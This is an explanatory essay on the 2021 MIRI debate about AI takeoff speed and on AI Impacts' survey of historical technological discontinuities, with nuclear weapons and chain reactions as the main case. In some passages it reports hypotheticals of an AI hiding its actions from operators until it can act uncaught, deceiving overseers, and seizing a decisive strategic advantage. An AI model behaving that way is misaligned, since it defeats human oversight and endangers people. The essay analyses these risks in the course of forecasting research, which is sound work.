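# Historical technology jumps as evidence in the 2021 debate on AI takeoff

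## The 2021 debate and why it turned to the history of technology

In September and October 2021, a small group of researchers debated in writing how artificial intelligence (AI) would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition known in the field as takeoff. Some expected a gradual takeoff, in which useful but weaker systems change the world for years before any system becomes overwhelming. Others thought a decisive system might appear with nothing comparably powerful before it. Nobody could observe a takeoff, so both camps turned to older inventions, including the atomic bomb and the aeroplane, and much of their debate was over what those inventions imply about AI.

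### The exchanges and the speakers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, set up the chat channels for the conversations. In its index, MIRI dates the series from early September to 27 November 2021, and most of the discussion of takeoff took place between 14 September and 2 October. Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the logs and posted them on the forum LessWrong as *2021 MIRI Conversations*. Publication ran from November 2021 to 28 February 2022, the day before MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the final posts. Bensinger deliberately kept the editing light. Speakers drop threads, answer questions from an hour earlier and concede points in passing, so readers often have to piece together a position from several evenings of conversation.

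Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued for a fast takeoff. He held that nobody yet knew how to build a fully general AI, that its arrival would probably surprise people, and that it could then very quickly reach a level where it might save or destroy the world. Bensinger made the related argument that the impact of the first such system depends on how general intelligence works. He considered this a question for computer science, on which the record of other inventions has little bearing.

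Paul Christiano was the chief gradualist. He thought that the essential technology already existed in systems like GPT-3, the language model that the company OpenAI had released in 2020, and that steady scaling would make it more and more useful over the coming decades. The page that introduces the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* places him at ARC, the Alignment Research Center, and lists three others who took up parts of his case:

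- Carl Shulman, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, expected wildly accelerating progress near the end, as AI helped to improve AI. He objected to adding a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment, which he called a separate miracle.
- Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, stressed the lag between a first prototype and any large effect. In between, on her account, comes a great deal of investment and research.
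- Rohin Shah, of the AI company DeepMind, started from the rarity of large jumps in the past and wanted a specific reason to expect one in AI.

Yudkowsky had already debated the economist Robin Hanson on much the same subject in 2008, and Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as the heir to Hanson's gradualism. Hanson had expected the first powerful AIs to be uploaded human brains. Christiano dropped that assumption but kept Hanson's economic reasoning.

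The gradualists also took the risk of catastrophe seriously. Cotra remarked during the exchanges that Shulman, who sided with Christiano against Yudkowsky on takeoff, put the probability of catastrophe higher than Christiano did. Christiano regarded the danger of AI with the wrong goals as almost independent of takeoff speed. Yudkowsky was willing to imagine a gradual path but thought that everyone would die at the end of it anyway. Takeoff speed does affect the conditions in which people have to act. On Christiano's view, the people handling the most dangerous systems will live in a world that AI has already transformed, with governments and markets reacting, whereas on the fast-takeoff view their world may look ordinary until very late.

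### What each side claimed

The debate centred on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across domains, including science, about as broadly as humans can. A program that only plays Go, even at a superhuman level, is not AGI. Some definitions are stricter than others. In a report on takeoff speeds, Open Philanthropy used the term for AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. That is a high bar, since a system could transform an economy while still failing at some of them.

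Christiano had set out his view three years earlier in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first, and that a slightly worse AGI would have almost as large an effect on the world. Together these premises imply that transformative effects begin before the most powerful system exists. He also argued that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone else to raise half that sum and train an AI that merely transformed the world.

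Christiano proposed defining a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly five times the recent rate of 3 to 4% that he gave in the dialogues. At that recent rate, output takes about twenty years to double.

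In the dialogues, he stated the central claim without relying on economics. He argued that whatever a world-ending system can do, earlier systems could do almost the same thing, but less well. If an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done so in a month, and that AI would have done it first.

Yudkowsky accepted that precursors exist, and said repeatedly that anyone who looks back over a development history will find some step that was continuous. But he rejected the inference that similar technologies have similar effects. He argued that a precursor can contain nineteen of the twenty necessary insights, or 95% of the technology, and have almost none of the impact. He asked for an example of a cryptocurrency that launched a year before Bitcoin with all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. In his example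 from AI, a system that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A successor that can hide everything can act without being caught, though it may differ very little in design and may arrive only hours later.

He also doubted that weaker systems would show up in economic output, because he thought rules and institutions block most of the gains that modest cleverness could bring. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, hardly matters if approval takes months. He therefore expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI could bypass those obstacles altogether. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as a one-year doubling.

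Cotra, Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to isolating the disagreement on 21 September, when they compared an AI that needs two years to improve itself to overwhelming power with one that needs two hours. They agreed that the slower system would become possible first, but disagreed about how long the gap would be. If the faster system arrived eighteen months later, it would overtake the slower one, whose existence would have made no difference, but if it arrived ten years later, the slower one would have reached overwhelming power long before. Christiano's rough guess was that the time required halves each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about thirteen halvings, which implies a gap of about thirteen years. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a regular curve. He thought the required time could fall from forever to almost nothing near a threshold, where a small change in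 design produces a large change in effect.

Nobody had the curve of future AI progress that would have easily settled the debate, so each side relied on its sense of how technologies usually behave.

### How history came in

Christiano's case drew on history from the start. When he presented his essay in 2018, he wrote that its basic argument had a great track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. In the essay, he asked believers in fast takeoff for the past examples that best fit their view.

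Yudkowsky answered on 14 September 2021, while commenting on the essay paragraph by paragraph in the chat. His list was a mixed one:

- humans and chimpanzees, whose brains are similar and whose effects on the planet are not;
- fission weapons;
- AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading professional at Go in 2016;
- the Wright brothers, with their wind tunnel and their attention to stability;
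- AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which astonished specialists;
- Transformers, the neural-network design behind GPT-3 and its successors.

He cited the example of humans and chimpanzees twice because he thought it showed what is possible in the design of minds. He also complained that the essay treated smooth progress as the default without naming smooth cases that a critic could examine.

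That night the two men tried to settle their disagreement by betting on the near future. Christiano expected income from Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, to start below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky thought he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. They also considered betting on whether world output would grow 10% in a single year, which Christiano thought very likely before any catastrophe and Yudkowsky thought hard to reach. But Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the world had ended. They found little to bet on because each believed his own theory fitted the ordinary present well.

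A week later Christiano proposed that they instead reconcile their views of past technologies before looking for bets. As he saw it, he was predicting that AI would resemble early computers, aeroplanes, cars, trains, solar panels or "basically anything else", and Yudkowsky was predicting that it would resemble nuclear weapons. He asked for any other technology that had such a sudden impact. Yudkowsky replied that one could as easily point to the Wright Flyer, the brothers' 1903 aeroplane. Christiano could also point to AI Impacts, a research group that had searched many technologies for sudden jumps.

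Two terms from statistics, reference class and base rate, help describe what they were doing. Suppose an official wants to know whether a planned railway will run over budget, and looks up a hundred earlier railways. Those hundred are the reference class, the set of past cases from which the forecast comes. If sixty of them ran over, the base rate is 60%. The difficulty is in choosing the class, since a railway under a mountain range may have more in common with six difficult tunnels than with the other ninety-four lines. Christiano drew AI's reference class widely, from technologies that many people work hard to improve. Yudkowsky distrusted the whole procedure. He said he discussed ships and bombs because he hoped to unravel his opponents' reasoning, and he did not think that bridge lengths or atomic weapons had anything to do with the matter. His own list of examples is slightly at odds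 with this position. But most of them serve to refute the claim that precursors always have comparable effects, which a few cases can do without supplying a forecast for AI.

### Three questions that the speakers ran together

The speakers often talked past one another because they used "jump" to mean three different things. The first was a rise in some measured quantity, such as explosive power per kilogram or skill at Go, far above its earlier trend. The second was an advance that immediately affected the world, in money, deaths, or the way people lived. The third was an advance that gave someone what the participants call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition.

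A sudden technical advance does not always have a large or immediate practical effect. AlphaFold 2 predicted protein shapes far better than its predecessor, yet Yudkowsky said in September 2021 that neither version had much affected the real world, and Christiano guessed that AlphaFold 2's value was small. The Wright Flyer succeeded where earlier machines had failed, but mass air travel took decades more work. Yudkowsky also pointed out that even the atomic bomb arguably did not change the outcome of the Second World War.

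Much of the confusion in the dialogues comes from answering one question with evidence about another. When Christiano asked for technologies with a sudden impact, he meant effects on the world, but the Wright Flyer is evidence about performance. Cotra recognized this and explained that the gradualist view predicts smooth progress in quantities that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not in the height reached by a flying machine when hardly anyone is building one. The later sections therefore consider the three questions separately for each historical case.

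Distinguishing sudden effects from sudden power also exposes a disagreement that more history could not easily settle. Christiano thought the two go together: if an AI could suddenly end the world, products worth $100 billion a year should also be appearing suddenly, and they were not. Yudkowsky thought one could occur entirely without the other. A regulator can keep a brilliant product off the market for years, but an AI that has seized control does not need regulatory approval.

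## How AI Impacts measured sudden jumps, and what it found

AI Impacts started its search for sudden jumps in 2015 and published its main results in April 2020, about a year and a half before the dialogues. Its researchers wanted a base rate for leaps far ahead of trend, as a starting point for judging how likely one is in AI. They called such a leap a discontinuity and measured it by how many years earlier the progress arrived than the past trend predicted. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) reports 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, but only ten events that the researchers considered both very large and clear. The gap between those two numbers comes largely from decisions about how to measure.

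### Finding cases and choosing what to measure

In August 2015, AI Impacts (2015) offered the public between $50 and $500 for each good example of a sudden jump. Entrants had to email a paragraph, with sources, naming an invention and the quantity it had abruptly improved. The group paid more for larger and sharper jumps, ideally more than twenty times the normal annual progress in under a year. It also preferred broad categories to narrow ones, since the rapid spread of one version of one program is little evidence about software in general. The group then knew of two good cases, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors, and guessed that another as good as nuclear weapons would earn about $500. It closed the offer in November 2016.

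The survey came partly from Yudkowsky's side of the debate, although the gradualists later made more use of it. Researchers from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, founded AI Impacts, according to *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (Hsu, 2015), an article in the magazine *Discover*.

The bounty was one source of candidates. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also mentions questions on Facebook and Quora, personal communications, and a Google Images search for graphs with an abrupt turn. Together these produced around ninety suggestions. The researchers never finished investigating about fifty of them, and they dropped many because they could not find the data.

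A suggestion such as "the cotton gin", a machine that pulls the seeds out of raw cotton, had to be turned into a quantity before it could be plotted. One could measure the cotton that a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries, and a gin that transformed one of these might barely affect another. The researchers chose metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and for which they could find figures. They avoided metrics that would jump for trivial reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and close copies of a metric already known to jump. For example, if explosive power per gram jumps, explosive power per gram per bomber crew will jump too, so counting both would add nothing.

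### From a record to a number of years

For each new record in a series of dates and values, the researchers calculated how fast the quantity had been growing until then. They assumed that growth was either linear, adding the same amount each year, or exponential, adding the same percentage each year, unless the data very clearly followed some other curve. They treated ambiguous cases as exponential. The calculation could use only part of the history: if a quantity had stayed flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbed steeply, they might judge a record set in 1992 against the growth since 1967. They took the average rate between the first and last points of the period they chose.

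AI Impacts illustrates the next step with an invented case. Five years ago a quantity stood at 600 units, and it had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain is 200 units, which at the old rate would have taken 100 years. Five of those years have really passed, so the new development is 95 years ahead of schedule. As a formula:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past rate per year − years elapsed

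For an exponential trend, the same reasoning applies to percentage growth. If the researchers had treated the invented series as exponential, with growth of a third of one percent a year, the step from 600 to 800 would have represented about 86 years of growth, and the discontinuity would have been about 81 years. A real example is the superconductor record of 1987. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year until the discovery of one ceramic compound raised it from around 30 kelvin to over 90. At the earlier rate, a rise of some 60 kelvin would have taken roughly the 140 years that AI Impacts reports.

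A discontinuity of ten to a hundred years counts as moderate, and one of at least a hundred years as large, so the invented example just misses being large. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress comes at once, progress has only returned to the trend, and the researchers record no discontinuity because they subtract the elapsed years. They also do not score any point with fewer than two earlier points, because there is no earlier trend to compare it with.

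This calculation gives a figure for any series, however irregular, so a researcher also judged whether each discontinuity really broke from a well-formed trend. AI Impacts called those that did robust. Only 14 of the 39 large discontinuities passed. Those that failed include the balloon altitude records of 1784 and 1803, each more than a thousand years ahead of trend by this calculation, and a jump in the number of books produced in Western Europe, a series with one value every fifty or a hundred years. Katja Grace observes in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that when a noisy series has points a century apart, it is not very surprising to find one of them a century ahead of the curve. Grace is the survey's first-named author, and the robustness judgements in the 2020 update are her own.

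### How the choice of trend changes the answer

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because AI Impacts had no long data series for ships in general. The substitution is reasonable because three years before the launch, the world's largest ship was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship, so the trend for all ships cannot have been much steeper. Against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead in tonnage, an old measure of cargo capacity, and 407 years ahead in displacement, the weight of the ship.

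But the warships' growth was closer to hyperbolic than exponential. On a hyperbola, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, and the curve heads for infinity at a finite date. For the navy's tonnage, that date was about 1869. The curve passes every possible ship size by then, so no ship launched in 1858 could have been more than about 11 years ahead of it in tonnage. Changing only the assumed curve, and keeping the same data, puts the *Great Eastern* 11 years ahead in tonnage and 13 in displacement.

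The hyperbola describes the warships more neatly, since it also removes all eleven of the moderate discontinuities that AI Impacts found in their tonnage on the usual assumptions. But it failed as a forecast. Shipbuilders took some forty years to surpass the *Great Eastern* on many measures, and ships never grew infinitely large, as the curve predicted. On either view, the *Great Eastern* was far larger than its predecessors, but it is uncertain how much it should have surprised an observer in 1857. There is a similar ambiguity in the argument about AI. Christiano expected growth itself to accelerate, so he could consider an advance on schedule even if someone extrapolating a steady percentage would call it a jump.

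The size of a jump also depends on the measure used. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent investigation, measures the ship by length. At 211 metres, it was not quite twice as long as the ships before it, and only about 40 years ahead by that measure.

The rate of earlier progress has an even stronger influence, because the formula divides by it. When that rate is very low, a modest advance can count as thousands of years of progress. The Eiffel Tower is the clearest case in the survey. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts it about 10,000 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built. Egyptian builders had set a record of 146.5 metres that stood for nearly four thousand years, and by 1884 the Washington Monument had raised it only to 169.3 metres. The Eiffel Tower, at 300 metres, added about 131 metres in 1889. For that to equal 10,000 years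 of progress, the earlier rate must have been about 1.3 centimetres a year.

The researchers then compared the Eiffel Tower with the tallest freestanding structures still standing at each date. This record had fallen when old church spires were damaged, and builders in the 1870s and 1880s were raising it again. Measured against this faster trend, the tower was 54 years ahead. Grace accepted this figure as robust and rejected the larger one, nominally 10,000 years, so the tower counts as a moderate discontinuity and is not on the list of the largest.

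Dividing by the past rate also makes it harder for a jump to register as large in a fast-moving field than in a slow one. A quantity that doubles every year would have to grow about a thousandfold in a single step to land ten years ahead of its trend, and by a factor of about 10³⁰ to land a hundred years ahead. An AI metric that was already improving quickly could therefore jump far enough to astonish people in the field and still not register as large. This is a serious weakness in the unit for the takeoff debate, so it is often worth looking at the ratio between the new value and the old one as well.

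The measure can also miss a change of pace. The land speed record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, but around the time of the first jet-propelled cars it began rising by 164. Yet when AI Impacts compared the records with a single straight line through all of them, no car was more than ten years ahead of the trend. When the researchers broke the history into several lines, four cars were between 12 and 25 years ahead. Someone living through those years would presumably have noticed the change either way.

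### The ten large, robust events

The finished survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and fifteen contained a large one. There were 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. One invention can cause discontinuities in several trends, so the 88 came from 63 events. Ten of these events produced a large, robust discontinuity in at least one trend, and Grace describes each of the ten in her April 2020 update. The sizes in the table come mostly from AI Impacts' studies of individual technologies, including *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* for the two telegraph cables and *Historic trends in bridge span length* for the bridge.

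| Event | Year | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
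| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 for payloads, over 100 for passengers |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
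| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The ten events account for all 14 of the large, robust discontinuities. The pyramid counts three times because the survey includes three overlapping trends for the height of structures, and the *Great Eastern* and the transatlantic flight count twice each. Five other events produced robust discontinuities of moderate size, among them the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, the Dubai skyscraper that took the height record in 2009.

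The table lists jumps in performance, and several of them had little practical benefit. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds, lost money for years, and was later used to lay cable, including the second transatlantic telegraph cable. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. It fired a small shell, wore out its barrel quickly, and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suspects that such a gun had been possible for some time and that nobody had thought it worth building. If so, the altitude record jumped because an army wanted an unusual weapon, and the underlying technology need not have advanced suddenly.

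The first transatlantic telegraph cable was a more useful advance, but it only sped up short messages. It took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, and it failed after about a month. A ship would have been quicker for texts of more than about 1,400 words, even though the crossing took over a week. A researcher who measured the speed of sending a long letter might therefore have found no progress in 1858.

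Four of the ten events concern speed across the Atlantic, partly because even a very fast vehicle is left out of the record if it cannot cross the ocean. For example, the Soviet R-7, an intercontinental missile, cut the minimum time for sending a military payload from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must reach a certain speed to travel a given distance. By Grace's rough calculation, even the shortest Atlantic crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so the first missile to manage it was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane.

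Rockets could have improved steadily up to that point without appearing in the Atlantic record. Someone who followed trends in both rockets and aeroplanes could have predicted that the record would jump as soon as a rocket had the range. Smooth progress can therefore produce a large discontinuity when it crosses a threshold, and the discontinuity need not surprise experts. This partly supports both sides of the debate, since Yudkowsky expected thresholds to matter in AI and Christiano expected people to see the precursors.

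### Famous inventions without a jump

Some of the most celebrated advances in the survey barely show in the figures, and penicillin is the best known of these. The researchers looked at deaths from syphilis in the United States between 1916 and 2015, expecting penicillin to have caused a sudden fall. Deaths fell a great deal, but the steepest decline began slightly before the drug could have been in broad use, and no year was more than ten years ahead of the trend. Grace explains that an effective treatment already existed. Doctors had only recently moved on from mercury, and some had deliberately infected patients with malaria. Among patients who took either drug, penicillin seems to have been little more effective than its predecessor, though it was far less unpleasant to take. The benefit to patients may still have been large. The researchers had no good numbers for the total burden of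 treatment, but their rough impression was that it had already been falling fast.

AI Impacts also found no jump in particle accelerators, which physicists use to smash matter together at high speed. It used three measures of performance, including the energy of the particles and the energy available in a collision, and no advance on any of them was more than ten years ahead of the earlier trend. One might have expected a jump because the field is so close to basic physics, which also gave rise to nuclear weapons.

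AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a link can carry by the distance it can carry it. The study reports no discontinuity of ten years or more in this quantity from 1840 to 2015, and none in the total capacity of transatlantic cables from 1956 to 2018. According to a note added in 2023, the study contains uncorrected errors, but its conclusion is probably still right. The longer period includes the telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, which were each more than a thousand years ahead of the previous trend in the speed of a short message. Whether the history of communication shows large jumps therefore depends on which reasonable metric is used.

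The best estimate puts Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day, but the data are too poor for the result to count as robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead, most likely because the researchers lack data on earlier machines. American cotton production was growing just as fast before Whitney's gin as after it. Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition, showed a discontinuity of ten years or more.

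These cases show that an invention can deserve its fame and still have arrived roughly when past trends would have led people to expect. So when either side in the dialogues cites a technology that "changed everything", its reputation alone is not enough to tell whether progress was sudden.

### How far to trust the counts

The researchers chose their trends because somebody thought they might contain a jump. AI Impacts says that this skews the collection heavily towards large discontinuities, and that the aim was to learn how easy such jumps are to find and in what circumstances they arise. The group offers its figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Some jumps may also be missing from the count, since the researchers examined some trends over only a limited period. Dividing ten events by 38 trends does not give a base rate for technology, because the 38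 are trends that people suggested or the researchers came across, and for which data existed, rather than a sample from a defined reference class.

Those figures are often weak. The data on Royal Navy ships and the world's tallest structures come largely from Wikipedia tables and lists, which the researchers only partly checked. For early centuries, a missing record can create a false jump, as may have happened with cotton gins. Several people worked on the survey over at least five years, and their methods varied until they tried to make them consistent in 2019.

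The judgement of robustness protects against some of this, but it rests on one person's sense of how the trend would plausibly continue, and another researcher might judge differently. For example, the Meidum Pyramid followed the Pyramid of Djoser by about forty years and was itself about a thousand years ahead of the trend, but Grace left it out because, after one such leap, she could not say what the trend now was. Her decision is defensible, but someone more interested in the pace of Egyptian building than in single breaks might have counted both pyramids or treated them as a single spurt.

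Grace had corrected so many errors that she could not imagine there were none left. She would not have been surprised to see the list of robust events change by one or two items, but she would have been surprised if it gained or lost more than three. Her estimate seems about right for the largest cases. Nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than anything before them, and no plausible correction to the earlier data would bring them back to the trend. The result for a bridge or a superconductor that is a little over a hundred years ahead of the trend depends much more on the choice of starting date.

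### Progress that starts from zero

The survey excludes the first appearance of a new kind of thing. The number of such things goes from zero to one, and because the past rate of progress is zero, dividing by it gives an infinite discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an earlier review of arguments about AI, explicitly excludes these cases from its claim that large jumps are rare. It gives the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. The number of Xootrs in the world made infinitely many years of progress on the first day of production, but that jump was unimportant.

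The group wrote that review when it had verified only about five discontinuities, well before the 2020 counts. But the later method has the same effect, because the researchers did not score a data point unless at least two others came before it. Their series of flight speed records begins in 1903, for example, so the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could not count as a jump in it.

The survey excludes a new kind of technology only if nothing older can be compared with it on the chosen metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable counts because ships had carried messages across the Atlantic for centuries. Compared with ships, the cable was a large jump.

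Whether this matters for AI depends on an argument AI Impacts considered, called "starting high". The first AGI may have a large amount of some important ability that no earlier system had at all, just as the first aeroplane was about 40 feet wide without a series of smaller ones leading up to it. Yudkowsky's view of the decisive system is similar, since he expected its precursors to have almost no impact. If they had none, there would be no earlier trend in impact for the decisive system to break.

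AI Impacts was not persuaded. It argued that when technologies start high, they tend to do so on measures that matter little, such as the width of an aeroplane. If a new ability mattered to people, they would already have been pursuing the same end by other means, and some broader quantity would jump when the ability appeared. An AGI that could transform the economy, for example, would also transform the ability to turn resources into profit, which people have been improving for a very long time. This reply is good for abilities that have buyers, but weaker for one that nobody was selling or measuring, such as an AI's capacity to deceive its operators. The group conceded that it might not have looked properly at how unusual new technologies affect very broad measures. It said it would find the opposing argument more compelling if someone could name a technology that started high on something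 important without disturbing any older trend.

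## Nuclear weapons: the jump both sides accepted

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that the atomic bomb was a jump but disagreed about what it implied. Christiano called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his own argument, and Yudkowsky put them on his first list of counterexamples. The bomb improved one property of explosives by a factor of thousands, but it was probably no cheaper than TNT for an equally large explosion, and the first country to have it gained less power over others than the size of the jump might suggest.

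### Thousands of times the power, at about the same price

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would produce the same explosion as one kilogram of each. This number stayed within a narrow range for more than a thousand years, from gunpowder to the chemical explosives of the Second World War. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that no explosive made by 1940 was twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. In 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for its weight.

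AI Impacts treated the earlier progress as exponential, with explosives doubling in power roughly every 600 years, and calculated that Fat Man, the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 7,000 years ahead of trend. The choice of trend matters much less here than it does for the *Great Eastern*. A linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, still puts the bomb more than 3,000 years ahead. The data slightly understate the jump because the researchers counted the weight of the whole bomb but only the explosive material in conventional weapons. The answer to the question about a measured quantity, one of the three that the speakers conflated, is therefore a clear yes in this case.

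The figures for cost look very different. AI Impacts estimated what it cost, in 2014 dollars, to produce an explosion equal to that of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | about $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |

The average spreads the $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that developed the bomb, over the nine bombs built by the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll. Each had the power of about 20,000 tons of TNT. By either figure, a nuclear explosion cost more than an equally powerful TNT explosion.

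A new bomb can release thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives but little or no more per dollar, if its cost per kilogram rises by a similar factor. By AI Impacts' figures, atomic bombs released 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT and cost more than 7,000 times as much per kilogram.

This evidence is weak. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral just before take-off that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The prices of conventional explosives are from a quarter of a century before the bomb and cover only the raw material. AI Impacts found no long series of prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in cost, and concluded only that a surprising improvement seems unlikely. It gives a very rough figure of $400 per ton for much later weapons, so nuclear explosives eventually became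 far cheaper.

The comparison also leaves out delivery. A single aeroplane could carry an atomic bomb, whereas the same destruction with ordinary bombs took a large fleet. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suspects that the planes and crews cost much more than the bombs they carried. If so, the cost of destroying a city may have fallen suddenly even though the cost of explosive energy did not. That would be a problem for the gradualists, who expect progress to be smoothest in whatever people most want, because a government at war presumably wants destroyed targets more than cheap explosive energy.

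Another question is why so new a weapon cost about as much as the old ones. Grace considered one possible gradualist explanation, that people take up a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, and found that it does not fit the bomb. On this view, if costs fall a little every year, a project that is a great bargain this year was already a good one last year, and someone would have done it then. But a few years before 1945, even physicists generally thought such a weapon impossible, so nobody had been waiting for the cost to fall.

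In a later post, *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) guesses instead that the United States may have kept paying for speed until the bomb was only about as good value as older weapons. Enriching uranium by several methods at once took about half of the project's budget, and other countries later built their bombs for much less. If she is right, the bomb's unremarkable price reflects wartime haste and gives little support to the idea that cost-effectiveness naturally improves smoothly.

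### Why the first bomb was so powerful

The main cause of the jump was a natural gap in energy density between chemical and nuclear sources. Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging atoms, while nuclear weapons release it from atomic nuclei. In the figures Grace collected, TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, while uranium used in a breeder reactor yields about 80 million. Hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel on her list, stores 142 megajoules per kilogram, and tritium, the least energy-dense nuclear source, stores more than 580,000. The list has nothing in between, so better chemicals could not have led gradually to the bomb.

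A powerful new energy source can still bring only a modest improvement at first. The first jet cars to beat piston-engined cars, for example, were only slightly faster. Grace argues that nuclear weapons could not have started this way because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. With too little uranium or plutonium, too many neutrons escape and there is no nuclear explosion.

A reader commented on her post that very small nuclear explosions are possible. A badly made device can "fizzle", blowing itself apart before it releases much energy, and the later American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. But the Davy Crockett's warhead weighed around 25 kilograms, so by weight it was still hundreds of times as powerful as TNT. The objection therefore weakens the claim that a small first bomb was impossible more than it weakens the claim that power per kilogram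 jumped.

The first bombs were also poor weapons by later standards. According to Grace, the best nuclear explosive by 1960 was 5 million times as powerful as TNT and more than a thousand times as powerful as the best of 1945. Like the technologies on Christiano's list, the bomb began as a crude prototype and improved for years, but its prototype could already destroy a city.

### The chain reaction as a model of thresholds

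Yudkowsky drew more on an earlier event. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started the first self-sustaining chain reaction in a pile of graphite and uranium. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, while others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

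Suppose that two piles each begin with 1,000 fissions, and that k is 0.999 in one and 1.001 in the other. After *n* generations, the number of fissions in the latest generation is 1,000 × kⁿ:

| Generations | k = 0.999 | k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 1,001 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 2,717 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 148,000 |
| 10,000 | fewer than 1 | 22 million |

The two values of k differ by only 0.2 per cent, so an observer could hardly tell the piles apart after one generation. After 5,000 generations, one reaction has nearly died out and the other is about 22,000 times as large.

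The physicists approached this threshold gradually, building the pile in layers. Yudkowsky's older essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* recounts Fermi's calculation that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. In the exchange of 14 September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky asked whether anyone had built an almost critical pile before the first critical one, and answered, "Yes, one hour earlier." The earlier pile contained almost everything that the critical one did, but it could not sustain a reaction.

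Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to Christiano's claim that an AI mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky accepted the order but saw no reason why the gap should be five years rather than five days. In the analogy, k is how much further improvement each improvement to the AI makes possible. An AI with k just below 1 soon runs out of improvements to make, while one with k just above 1 keeps going, and the two may have nearly the same design.

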